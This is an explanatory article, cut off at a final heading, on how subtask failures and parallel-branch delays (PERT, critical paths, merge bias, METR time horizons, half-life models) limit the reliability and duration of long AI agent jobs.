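# How delays and failures in subtasks add up and limit long AI agent tasks

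## What does it mean to treat an agent's job as a network of subtasks?

An AI agent is an AI model, today nearly always a large language model, combined with software that lets it act on a computer instead of only answering questions. This software, called a scaffold, gives the model tools such as a command line or a file editor. It carries out the action the model selects, returns the result, and repeats the cycle until the model submits its work or reaches its limit on time or text. An agent with the goal "find out why this program crashes and repair it" can go through many such cycles without human help.

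A large job is made up of subtasks, each of which has its own output, can succeed or fail, and takes an uncertain amount of time. Suppose a shop wants to move its ordering system to a new database. Someone has to list what the old database holds, design the new one, build it, and write a tool to copy the records across. After that, six parts of the shop's software, including the basket, payments and the stock list, need changes, which can be made in parallel. Then someone has to test everything together and switch the shop over.

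A subtask has a dependency when it needs the output of another subtask. The job can be drawn as a project network, in which each subtask is a box and an arrow runs from box A to box B if B cannot start until A has finished. Subtasks with no chain of arrows between them can run in parallel, on several agents or several copies of one agent. A box with several incoming arrows is a merge point, which cannot start until the slowest of the branches leading into it has finished.

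Whoever draws the network chooses how finely to divide the job. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, noted that a single job in such a diagram could be typing a report, or all the development work behind the report plus the typing. This choice matters for agents because a claim like "the agent gets 90% of subtasks right" means little unless we know how big the subtasks are.

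### Where the networks come from

Two American groups developed this way of describing projects in the late 1950s. One was a joint effort by the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, which began in December 1956, according to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989), and led to the Critical Path Method, or CPM. Planners at the time tried to settle the jobs, their order, their durations and their costs all in the same sitting. Kelley and Walker separated the order of the work from its timetable. They built a project's diagram one job at a time by asking what comes immediately before the job, what comes immediately after it, and what can go on at the same time. These questions let them handle projects of up to 1,600 jobs.

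The other method, PERT (Program Evaluation Research Task, later Program Evaluation and Review Technique), came from the US Navy office in charge of the Polaris submarine missile. Its managers already had a room full of charts that rated each part of the programme as in "good shape" or as having a "minor weakness". According to the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958), the charts could hide trouble because they didn't show how milestones depended on each other, so a late milestone might look trivial even if something important depended on it. The programme had perhaps 5,000 events worth tracking. The managers wanted to know when the whole thing would be ready, how likely a given date was, and which delays mattered, even though nobody could say exactly how long the research would take. Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues presented the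 method in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (1959), published in *Operations Research*. An early computer manual, *PERT Program Evaluation Review Technique* (1962), defined an activity as "a sub-task of the project", and the vocabulary has hardly changed since.

Both methods rest on the same small piece of arithmetic. In the original drawings the arrows are the jobs, and the circles where they meet are events, such as "design complete". If $y_{ij}$ is the duration of the job leading from event $i$ to event $j$, the earliest time at which event $j$ can happen is

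$$t_j = \max_i\,(t_i + y_{ij}),$$

where the maximum runs over all the jobs that end at $j$. Durations add up along a chain, and wherever chains meet, the latest arrival counts.

In the Navy report's worked example, one event has to wait for two activities. The first can start in week 47 and takes 11 weeks, so it ends in week 58. The second can start in week 70 and takes 15 weeks, so it ends in week 85. The event therefore cannot happen before week 85, and the branch that was ready in week 58 has 27 weeks of slack. Continuing the calculation to the end of the network puts the final event in week 92. The chain of activities that determines this date is the critical path. Losing a week anywhere on it delays the whole project by a week, but a branch with slack can run a little late without delaying the project.

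PERT also accounted for uncertainty in how long each activity would take. Engineers gave an optimistic time $a$, a most likely time $m$ and a pessimistic time $b$ for each activity, and the PERT team turned these into an average, $(a+4m+b)/6$, and a variance, $((b-a)/6)^2$. In the team's example, summing the averages and variances along the critical path put the final event at week 92, with a standard deviation of about six weeks. The schedule called for week 82, and the chance of meeting it was 5%. PERT uses only the path that is longest on average, so its dates are too early where branches meet (the size of this error is called merge bias).

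### Finished and right are different things

The Navy team behind PERT looked for a criterion that would combine time, resources and technical performance, but found none they could use, so they scheduled time alone. A PERT network therefore shows how long activities take, with no way to represent an activity that finishes with a wrong result. This was a fair simplification for a missile programme because, if the milestone is a successful test, a failed test just makes the activity take longer.

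Describing subtasks only by their duration is a poor simplification for AI agents, because an agent can hand in a subtask early with a mistake in it. The next subtask then starts on time and builds on the mistake. This is a silent error, meaning one that does not stop the work and is found only when someone or something checks. Each subtask in the network therefore needs a probability of success as well as a duration, so that we can calculate both the probability that the whole job is right and the time until it is done.

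Slack protects the finishing date but does nothing for correctness. In the shop example, a payments module that charges customers twice ruins the job whether it is ready two days early or finishes last. Checking or redoing a subtask makes a correct result more likely, but it also takes time.

An agent's job may not fit such a diagram well. Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, named two assumptions behind most network models, and neither is safe to make about an agent's job. The first is that planners know all the activities in advance and can tell where one stops and the next begins. The second is that the duration of one activity does not influence the duration of another.

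The assumption that activities vary independently has held up poorly even on ordinary projects. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) compared forecast and actual times for a family of five projects. If the activities had varied independently, the total times should have scattered modestly around the forecasts. Instead, three of the five fell in the most extreme 1% at one end or the other. Trietsch and Baker's explanation is that all the activities in a project share a factor that makes them run fast or slow together. An agent uses the same model for every subtask of a job, which is at least as good a reason to expect shared causes.

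Knowing the activities in advance is harder still. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix uncovers new problems. Nobody can draw the network for such a task before the work starts. The Navy team had the same difficulty with research, so they expected to change the plan often. An agent's network is also best treated as a current guess at the structure of the job, to be redrawn as the work goes on. The standard network also has no loops, so it has to be extended to include rework (going back to redo something because of an error found later).

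### What a time horizon measures

Many of the best-known figures for how long a job AI agents can manage are METR's time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which the agent has a stated predicted chance of success, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Calculating it takes three steps.

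METR first times people on tasks that come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster, without losing any of its functions, takes eight hours. METR hires skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically has about four human attempts, but that 29% of the tasks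 had no usable timings, so an expert's estimate is used instead.

Next, agents attempt the same tasks, several times each, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

Finally METR fits a curve for each agent that relates its success rate to the human time $t$. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula, which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $t$. With natural logarithms it simplifies to

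$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, since the fraction equals one half when $t=h$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ is $h\,(1/p-1)^{1/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.86. An agent with that $\beta$ and a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a fifty-hour one.

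The human times are approximate. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the horizon is closer to the contractors' times. The scale is weakest for very long tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its collection could not support measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

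The hours in an agent's "time horizon" are hours of human work, used to measure how difficult a task is. The agent's own running time is not part of the calculation, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the reading that an agent with a two-hour horizon can work for two hours before it breaks down. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, though it might also run all night on the same task and fail.

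When an agent has a 50% chance of success at a given task length, much of the uncertainty is about which task it gets, because its chances vary from task to task. METR looked at GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

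METR's definition of task length also requires the parts of a task to be connected. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one without talking to each other. Drawn as a network, the job would be a thousand boxes, one for each problem, with no arrows between them. An agent that solves such problems 90% of the time will get about 900 right, which may be useful, but it will almost certainly get some wrong. If the job succeeds only when every answer is right, the chance of success depends heavily on the number of problems, and the horizon alone doesn't show how heavily. METR records whether an agent passed a whole task, and its fitted curve doesn't include subtasks.

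### The running example

The shop's move to a new database has 12 subtasks: four in sequence, then six in parallel, then two in sequence. The six parallel subtasks lead to a merge point, because the joint test cannot begin until all six are finished. This structure makes it easy to work out how the subtasks affect the whole job.

Each subtask takes the agent one hour on average, though durations vary. The time a human expert would need is not specified. Enough copies of the agent are available to run all six parallel subtasks at once. Each subtask has a 0.9 probability of being correct, and the job is correct only if all 12 subtasks are. To begin with, subtasks succeed or fail independently of one another, their durations are also independent, and a failed subtask takes as long as a successful one and gives no sign that it failed. The 0.9 was chosen for easy arithmetic and does not describe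 any particular agent.

The job contains 12 hours of work on average. Adding the average durations along any path from start to finish gives $4+1+2=7$ hours, which is how long a planner using the critical path would expect the job to take. There are six such paths, one through each parallel subtask, and the critical one is the path through whichever subtask runs slowest.

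## How fast does the chance of success fall as subtasks are added?

The shop's job is right only if all 12 of its subtasks are. Imagine that the agent does the whole job 100 times. It lists the contents of the old database correctly in about 90 of the runs. Because subtasks fail independently, it also designs the new database correctly in about 90% of those 90 runs, which leaves 81. After the third subtask about 73 runs are still free of mistakes, and after the twelfth about 28 are. In general, if subtask $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent,

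$$P(\text{job right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

This product rule becomes $p^n$ when every subtask has the same probability $p$. For the shop, $0.9^{12} = 0.28$.

The six parallel subtasks lower the chance of success as much as the six in sequence. Running them in parallel saves time, but the shop still needs all six outputs to be right, so each subtask multiplies the chance of success by 0.9. In *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, Yang and Zhu (2026) use the same product of success probabilities for agents working in sequence and for parallel agents whose outputs are all needed, with only the expected time differing between the two.

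An agent can succeed in only 28% of runs while getting an average of just 1.2 subtasks wrong per run. Exactly one subtask is wrong in 38% of runs, so fixing a single subtask would correct more than half of the failed runs.

### How many subtasks can an agent get through?

We can also turn the rule round and ask how many subtasks an agent can complete before its chance of success drops to some level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

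$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to relate a model's accuracy on one step to the length of task it can finish.

| Chance that each subtask is right | Chance that all 12 are right | Subtasks until success falls to 80% | Subtasks until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 4.4 | 13.5 |
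| 0.99 | 0.89 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 223 | 693 |

Raising the accuracy of each subtask from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets the agent complete about ten times as many subtasks with the same chance of success, because the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. When the error rate $\varepsilon$ is small, $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is close to $-\varepsilon$, so the 50% length is about $0.69/\varepsilon$, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

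Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made up of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If the 50% length keeps doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, step accuracy rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling adds less to the short-task score than the one before, and the last adds only two points. Success on long jobs is also hard to predict from short tests, because 100 questions are barely enough to distinguish 98% accuracy from 99%, but an agent with 99% accuracy can do jobs twice as long.

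### The half-life model

A count of steps depends on how finely someone has divided the job. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got round this by measuring length in human time, as METR does. Suppose an agent's chance of failing in a very short piece of a task is $\lambda$ times the length of the piece. Cut a task of length $t$ into $n$ equal pieces. The product rule then gives a success probability of $(1-\lambda t/n)^n$, and as the pieces get smaller this approaches

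$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hazard rate, the chance of failing per unit of task length given no failure so far. Ord's model keeps it constant throughout the task. The chance of success over separate steps follows the same curve. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the match is exact if the decay rate per step is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 0.105 per subtask for the shop.

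The task length at which the chance of success falls to one half is called the half-life, $h = \ln 2/\lambda$, as with radioactive decay, and the curve can be written as $P = 2^{-t/h}$. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, a 25% chance on a four-hour task and a 6% chance on an eight-hour one.

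In this model, the chance of success doesn't depend on how we divide the task. Ord's example is a 60-minute task, which has the same chance of success whether we treat it as one piece, six ten-minute pieces, or one 20-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it gets both days right only 25% of the time.

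The horizon at any success rate $p$ is $\ln p/\ln 0.5$ times the half-life. That is about 1/3 of the half-life at 80% success, 1/7 at 90% and 1/69 at 99%. An agent with a half-life (50% horizon) of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours and 13 minutes, a 90% horizon of about an hour and a half, and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes.

Halving a constant hazard rate doubles all of these horizons. If the hazard rate falls during the task, halving it throughout more than doubles them, because the extra length lies in the safer, later part of the task. In a web version of the essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord wrongly extends the doubling claim to hazard rates that change during a task.

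### How well did the half-life model fit?

Kwa and colleagues had published plots of success against task length for six agents on METR's original 170 tasks, and Ord drew exponential curves over them. His curves fitted "roughly as well overall" as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. This counts in favor of the exponential curve, because it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. However, Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal test.

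The model also predicts an agent's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. That measurement may also be slightly too low, because METR later found that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten its fitted curves and so shorten the 80% horizons.

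The two curves differ much more on long tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, METR's curve (with a $\beta$ of 0.86) gives a 20% chance of success on a fifty-hour task, while the half-life model gives 3%. People's success rates in METR's data fell far more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts, from about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half to just over 20% at 12 hours. Ord put the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours at 6.25% by halving the success rate each time the length doubles. Under a constant hazard rate, each doubling squares the success rate, so the correct prediction is 0.4% and the gap is even wider than Ord thought. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the data may mix people of different skill, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord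 concluded from a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) that agents' hazard rates fall too, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against length cannot establish whether they do.

Two other groups of tasks give the exponential shape moderate support. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) used 50 problems from a website for computational mathematics and measured each problem's length by the times of its five fastest human solvers. They sorted the problems into six groups by length and fitted an exponential curve to the success rates of 22 model configurations. The median $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.92, and the half-lives ran from seven minutes to about four hours. The curve fitted three configurations poorly, with $R^2$ between 0.47 and 0.70. Holmes and Schmitt left out groups in which a model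 solved nothing, which are the groups most likely to show a fall faster than exponential. They call the result encouraging but not decisive, partly because such a problem often depends on a single idea, after which little work remains that could go wrong.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured task length in steps instead of human time, using nine mostly older models on artificial tasks. The form $p^n$ fitted the success rates better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Some of the exceptions were large. On a task that required following a chain of hidden links, Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-link chains. The product rule therefore predicts 76% for sixteen-link chains, but the model completed only 13% of them.

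### When one success is enough

Multiplying success probabilities is the right calculation only if every part has to succeed. Suppose instead that three agents each write the shop's payments module and the shop needs just one good version. With $k$ independent attempts, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one right}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each independent attempt at a module has a 0.9 chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 0.999. If all three had to succeed, the chance would be 0.73. The higher figure is useful only if someone can tell a good module from a bad one.

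Published scores use both calculations, which can show very different gaps between the same agents. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that involved using online services through their programming interfaces. The best and worst models were seven points apart when one success in five was enough, and 44 points apart when all five attempts had to succeed. The formulas predict a similar pattern. If attempts are independent, agents with success rates of 80% and 90% will both almost always succeed at least once in five tries, but will succeed all five times in only 33% and 59% of cases.

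### Which subtask should be improved first?

Real subtasks differ in reliability. Suppose the agent gets the shop's payments module right 60% of the time and each of the other 11 subtasks 95% of the time. The whole job then succeeds 34% of the time. Making the payments module perfect would raise that to 57%. Making all 11 of the others perfect would raise it to 60%, which is the highest it can go unless the payments module improves.

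Smaller improvements follow the same pattern. If $P$ is the chance that the whole job is right, its rate of change with respect to one subtask's reliability is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i} = \frac{P}{p_i},$$

which is largest where $p_i$ is smallest. An extra percentage point is worth most on the weakest subtask. The difference grows if a given effort removes a fixed share of the errors. Halving the error rate on payments takes the job from 34% to 46%, but halving it on one of the other subtasks takes the job only to 35%.

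This advice assumes that all subtasks take about the same effort to improve. Yang and Zhu drop that assumption and work out how to divide a fixed number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce) among agents working in sequence. In their example with five agents, the best division gives more tokens to the agents whose reliability rises slowly, but those agents still end up less reliable than the others. Yang and Zhu assumed the curve for how reliability grows with tokens, so their example shows how to reason about the division but not how many tokens to give each agent in practice.

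### The assumptions behind the product

These calculations all assume that failures are independent, that no mistake is later corrected, and that any mistake ruins the task. The formulas for length and half-life also assume that every step, or every minute of human work, is equally difficult. Each of these assumptions can be tested.

If subtasks don't fail independently, their individual success rates reveal little about the chance that the whole job succeeds. For two steps that each succeed half the time, the chance that both succeed ranges from 0, if they always fail on different occasions, to 50%, if they always fail together. For the shop's 12 subtasks at 0.9, the range is 0 to 90%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, examined records of four models at work and found that errors at different steps were linked.

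Differences in difficulty can raise or lower the chance of success, even when the average stays the same. Suppose six of the shop's subtasks always succeed and the other six succeed 80% of the time. The average is still 90%, and the job succeeds 26% of the time, slightly less than before. Now suppose instead that half of all shops have easy systems, where every subtask succeeds, and the other half have hard ones, where each subtask succeeds 80% of the time. The average is again 90%, but 53% of jobs succeed, because the failures are concentrated in the same jobs. GPT-5 always passed some of METR's tasks and always failed others, which looks more like the second case.

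Wan and colleagues tested the product rule by joining up to 20 subtasks into a chain. On the longest chains, models succeeded 33 percentage points more often than the product of their subtask success rates predicts. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which implies a 35% success rate on chains of 20, but it passed 73% of those chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which requires only the right final answer and the earlier results it depends on, and few of the subtasks depend on each other. Successful runs typically made only 14 calls for 20 subtasks, so agents were evidently skipping some. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the product rule would predict if only six of the 20 had to be right. The calculation should therefore include only the subtasks that the final result needs, because counting every subtask in the plan can make the job look much harder than it is.

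Recovering from mistakes also raises the chance of success. If the agent found and repaired half of its mistakes in the shop's job, each subtask would have an effective reliability of 0.95, and the job would succeed 54% of the time instead of 28%. Sinha and colleagues found that many models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones. This gives an agent that can recover more mistakes to repair, but it makes no difference if the first mistake ruins the job.

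## Why do jobs with parallel parts finish later than planned?

Running the shop's six middle subtasks in parallel doesn't improve the chance that the job comes out right, but it shortens the job considerably. We can work out how much time it saves with the critical-path calculation, in which each subtask starts when the last one it depends on finishes.

Planners don't know how long each task will take before work starts, so they usually use average durations. This works for a chain of tasks, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. At a merge point, it gives a finish date that is too early.

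Ballesteros-Pérez (2017) uses dice to explain this in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*. Suppose each branch takes as many days as the roll of a die, which averages 3.5. If the next subtask has to wait for two such branches, the average wait is about 4.5 days, because a low roll on one die doesn't offset a high roll on the other. With ten branches, there is an 84% chance that at least one takes six days, and the average wait is 5.8 days.

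Möhring (2001), in *Scheduling under Uncertainty*, proves that averages never give too late a date, whatever the network. Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_k$ be the lengths of the paths from start to finish. The job takes as long as the longest of them, $\max_i Y_i$, but a planner who works from averages gets $\max_i E(Y_i)$. Suppose path 1 has the largest average. However the durations turn out, the longest path is at least as long as path 1, so $Y_1 \le \max_i Y_i$. Taking averages gives

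$$\max_i E(Y_i) = E(Y_1) \le E\left(\max_i Y_i\right).$$

The two sides are equal only if one path is certain to be the longest. The gap between them, called the merge bias, can grow without limit as the network gains subtasks or durations become more variable.

PERT leaves this gap out because it ignores every path except the one with the longest average. The PERT team knew about the problem, and Malcolm and colleagues wrote in 1959 that their expected times were "always too small". According to Baker and Trietsch's *Research Notes for Chapter 16* (2019), the team took the shortcut because the Navy was in a hurry, and never suggested making it standard practice, though it became so.

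### The shop's six branches

For the shop's job, averages give 7 hours. Now let each duration follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour, which means that a subtask is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has been running. With six subtasks running at once, the first one finishes after 1/6 of an hour on average. Five are left, and the next of them finishes after another 1/5 of an hour, then 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The last subtask runs alone for a full hour. The stage therefore takes

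$$\tfrac16+\tfrac15+\tfrac14+\tfrac13+\tfrac12+1 = 2.45 \text{ hours}$$

on average, and the whole job takes 8.45. The chance of finishing within the planned 7 hours is 33%.

The delay is smaller when durations vary less. If durations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half an hour, the parallel stage averages 1.63 hours and the whole job about 7.6 hours. The chance of finishing within 7 hours is still only about 31%, because the job's total time is rarely far from its average.

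Field data suggest that the exponential case is more realistic for projects carried out by people. Trietsch and Baker report coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) from about 0.37 to above 2 for a range of real projects, with a median of about 1. The coefficient is 1 for the exponential distribution and 0.5 for the normal one used here. They also found that a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow cases, fitted the data well. With lognormal durations and a coefficient of 1, the shop's job averages 8.4 hours. An agent's durations could vary more or less than these.

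Ballesteros-Pérez says that merging also narrows the spread of the finishing time. This holds in the example with normally distributed durations, where the standard deviation is 0.5 hours for a single subtask and 0.32 hours for the parallel stage. With exponential durations, the standard deviation rises from 1 hour to 1.22 hours, so a merge point can make a job less predictable as well as later.

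### What happens with many more branches?

The delay always grows with the number of branches, but how fast it grows depends on how often very long durations occur. The table gives the average time in hours until all branches finish, for four distributions of branch duration that each average one hour.

| Duration of one branch | 2 branches | 6 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 2 hours | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
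| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.63 | 1.77 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| Exponential | 1.50 | 2.45 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 |
| Power law, at least half an hour | 1.33 | 2.22 | 2.84 | 8.87 | 28.0 |

In the uniform case, no branch can take more than two hours, which limits the delay. In the exponential case, each doubling of the number of branches adds about 0.69 hours to the wait. In the power-law case, the chance that a branch takes longer than $t$ hours is $1/(4t^2)$, and each doubling multiplies the wait by about 1.4. This heavy tail makes little difference to a job with six branches, which would finish slightly sooner than in the exponential case, but with 100 branches it affects the finishing time more than anything else. Agents' durations may well have a long tail, for instance because some runs include repeated attempts.

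Large websites had this problem long before AI agents did. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes a server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more for one request in 100. If a user's request needs answers from 100 such servers, the chances of each being quick multiply, just as the chances of each step being correct do. The chance that all 100 are quick is $0.99^{100} = 0.37$, so 63% of requests take a second or more. Even if only one answer in 10,000 is slow, almost one in five requests that depend on 2,000 servers will be slow.

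They also give measurements from a real Google service that sends each request to a very large number of servers. For a single server picked at random, 99% of answers arrived within 10 milliseconds, but 99% of whole requests finished within 140 milliseconds. That second figure would have been 70 milliseconds if the service had waited for only 95% of the servers, so waiting for the slowest 5% accounted for half of the time.

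To reduce these delays, Dean and Barroso send a second copy of any request that has gone unanswered for longer than usual and use whichever answer comes first. In one test, a program read 1,000 values stored across 100 servers and sent a second request if the first had no answer after 10 milliseconds. With this method, 99.9% of these reads finished within 74 milliseconds, down from 1,800, and the program sent 2% more requests. For search, they sometimes skip the slowest servers and return a slightly incomplete result, but that wouldn't work for a shop that needs all six of its modules.

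Duplicating subtasks could help the shop, though. Suppose two agents work on each of the six parallel subtasks and both stop when the first one finishes. If durations are exponentially distributed, the parallel stage falls from 2.45 hours to 1.23, and the whole job falls to 7.2 hours. Total agent time stays the same, because two agents each work for half an hour on average instead of one agent working for an hour.

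This is close to the best case, because it assumes the two copies are slow for unrelated reasons. Dean and Barroso note that duplicates work only when the cause of the delay doesn't tend to affect both copies at once. If the payments module takes long because the old code is messy, a second agent has to deal with the same code. The first copy to finish is also no more likely to be right, and it may have been quick because it skipped something.

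### Delays with a shared cause

The calculations so far assume that each subtask runs fast or slow independently of the others. Trietsch and Baker multiply every duration in a project by the same random number to represent a factor that all its activities share. For agents, this factor could be an overloaded model provider, vague instructions, or a codebase that is difficult for the model.

A shared factor slows or speeds up all the branches together, which reduces the merge bias because the job is less likely to wait for one late branch. If the branches always finished at the same time, there would be no merge bias. But a shared factor also widens the spread of the total duration. In a long chain of independent subtasks, overruns and early finishes largely cancel out, so the coefficient of variation of the total shrinks towards zero as subtasks are added. A shared factor affects every subtask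 in the same direction, so its effect doesn't cancel out. The coefficient of variation of the total therefore stays at least as large as that of the shared factor, however long the chain is.

The shop's job with normal durations shows both effects. If every pair of subtasks has a correlation of 0.5, the average finish time falls from 7.63 hours to 7.45, but the standard deviation doubles from 1.3 hours to 2.6. A promised time that has a 90% chance of being met is 9.3 hours if the subtasks are independent and 10.8 if they are correlated. PERT would give 8.7. For promises like this, the correlation matters more than the merge bias.

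Trietsch and Baker tested PERT on nine related projects. For each, they calculated the total activity time that PERT gave a 90% chance of staying within, and eight of the nine went over. Most of the error came from estimates that were consistently too optimistic, and the rest from assuming that activity times were independent. When they instead estimated the bias and the shared factor for each project from the other eight, the 90% limits held for eight of the nine. The same could be done for agents by comparing forecast and actual times on earlier jobs, provided that the model and the type of work have not changed much.

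### Working out the finishing time

The distribution of the shop's finish time is easy to calculate exactly because its network contains only subtasks in sequence and branches in parallel. For subtasks in sequence, we combine the distributions of their durations to get the distribution of the sum. For parallel branches, the chance that all have finished by time $t$ is the product of each branch's chance of doing so. Baker and Trietsch show that this method still works when all the durations are multiplied by a common factor, which can be applied at the end.

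Many networks can't be broken down in this way, because one subtask may feed several branches that later merge with different ones. According to Möhring, Hagstrom proved in 1988 that calculating the exact chance that such a network finishes by a given date is #P-complete, even if each duration can take only two values. This puts it among the hardest counting problems, so a fast general method is very unlikely.

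Treating the paths as independent gives too late an average finish. The shop's six paths share six of their seven subtasks, and giving each path its own copy of them puts the average finish at 8.7 hours with normal durations, more than an hour too late. Möhring proves that copying shared subtasks in this way never gives too early a finish when the durations are independent. The true average therefore lies between PERT's figure, here 7 hours, and the 8.7 hours from copying.

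Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, found a better approximation. Clark had worked on PERT, and gave an exact formula for the average of the larger of two normal variables, which may be correlated. If their means are $m_1$ and $m_2$, their standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and their correlation $\rho$,

$$E(\max) = m_1\,\Phi(\alpha) + m_2\,\Phi(-\alpha) + a\,\varphi(\alpha),$$

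$$a = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{m_1-m_2}{a},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. Two independent branches that both average one hour, with standard deviations of half an hour, finish after 1.28 hours on average. If one of them averages two hours instead, they finish after 2.03 hours, which is less than two minutes later than the longer branch alone. Merge bias is therefore mostly a problem where branches take about equally long, as they tend to when a planner has divided the work evenly.

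For more than two branches, we replace the first two with a single normal variable that has the mean and variance of their maximum, combine it with the third branch, and so on. The result is no longer exact, because the maximum of two normal variables isn't normal, but for the shop's six branches it is within a few seconds of the true average.

The usual method today is Monte Carlo simulation, which *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem* (Van Slyke, 1963) applied to these networks. A computer draws a random duration for each subtask, calculates when the job would finish, and repeats this thousands of times. Ten thousand runs give the average finish time of the shop's job to within about three minutes. Simulation can handle any distribution and any correlation, but Baker and Trietsch point out that the well-known papers, including Van Slyke's, assumed that subtask durations were independent.

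The critical path changes from run to run, and we can also use simulation to estimate how often each subtask lies on it. A subtask's criticality index is the probability that some longest path goes through it. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* defines the index of a path as the probability that no other path is longer. In the shop's job, each of the six subtasks in sequence has an index of 1, and each of the parallel ones has 1/6.

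Suppose the payments module takes two hours on average and the other five modules still average one. PERT would put payments on the critical path and give all the others slack. With exponential durations, payments finishes last only 37% of the time, and each of the others finishes last about 13% of the time. With normal durations and a standard deviation of half an hour, payments finishes last 76% of the time.

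The index also measures how much we gain by speeding up a subtask. If we make a subtask slightly shorter in every run, the job finishes earlier on average by the time saved multiplied by the index. In the exponential case, taking six minutes off the payments module makes the job finish about two minutes earlier, while taking six minutes off the database design makes it finish the full six minutes earlier. The index isn't enough for larger changes, or for changes in how variable a subtask is. *Sensitivity Analysis in Stochastic Scheduling* (Attanasio, 2026) derives exact formulas for the effects of small changes in both the averages and the spreads. Its example, a machine that drills holes in bowling balls, has 50 steps that form 57 different paths.

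### Agent workflows as networks

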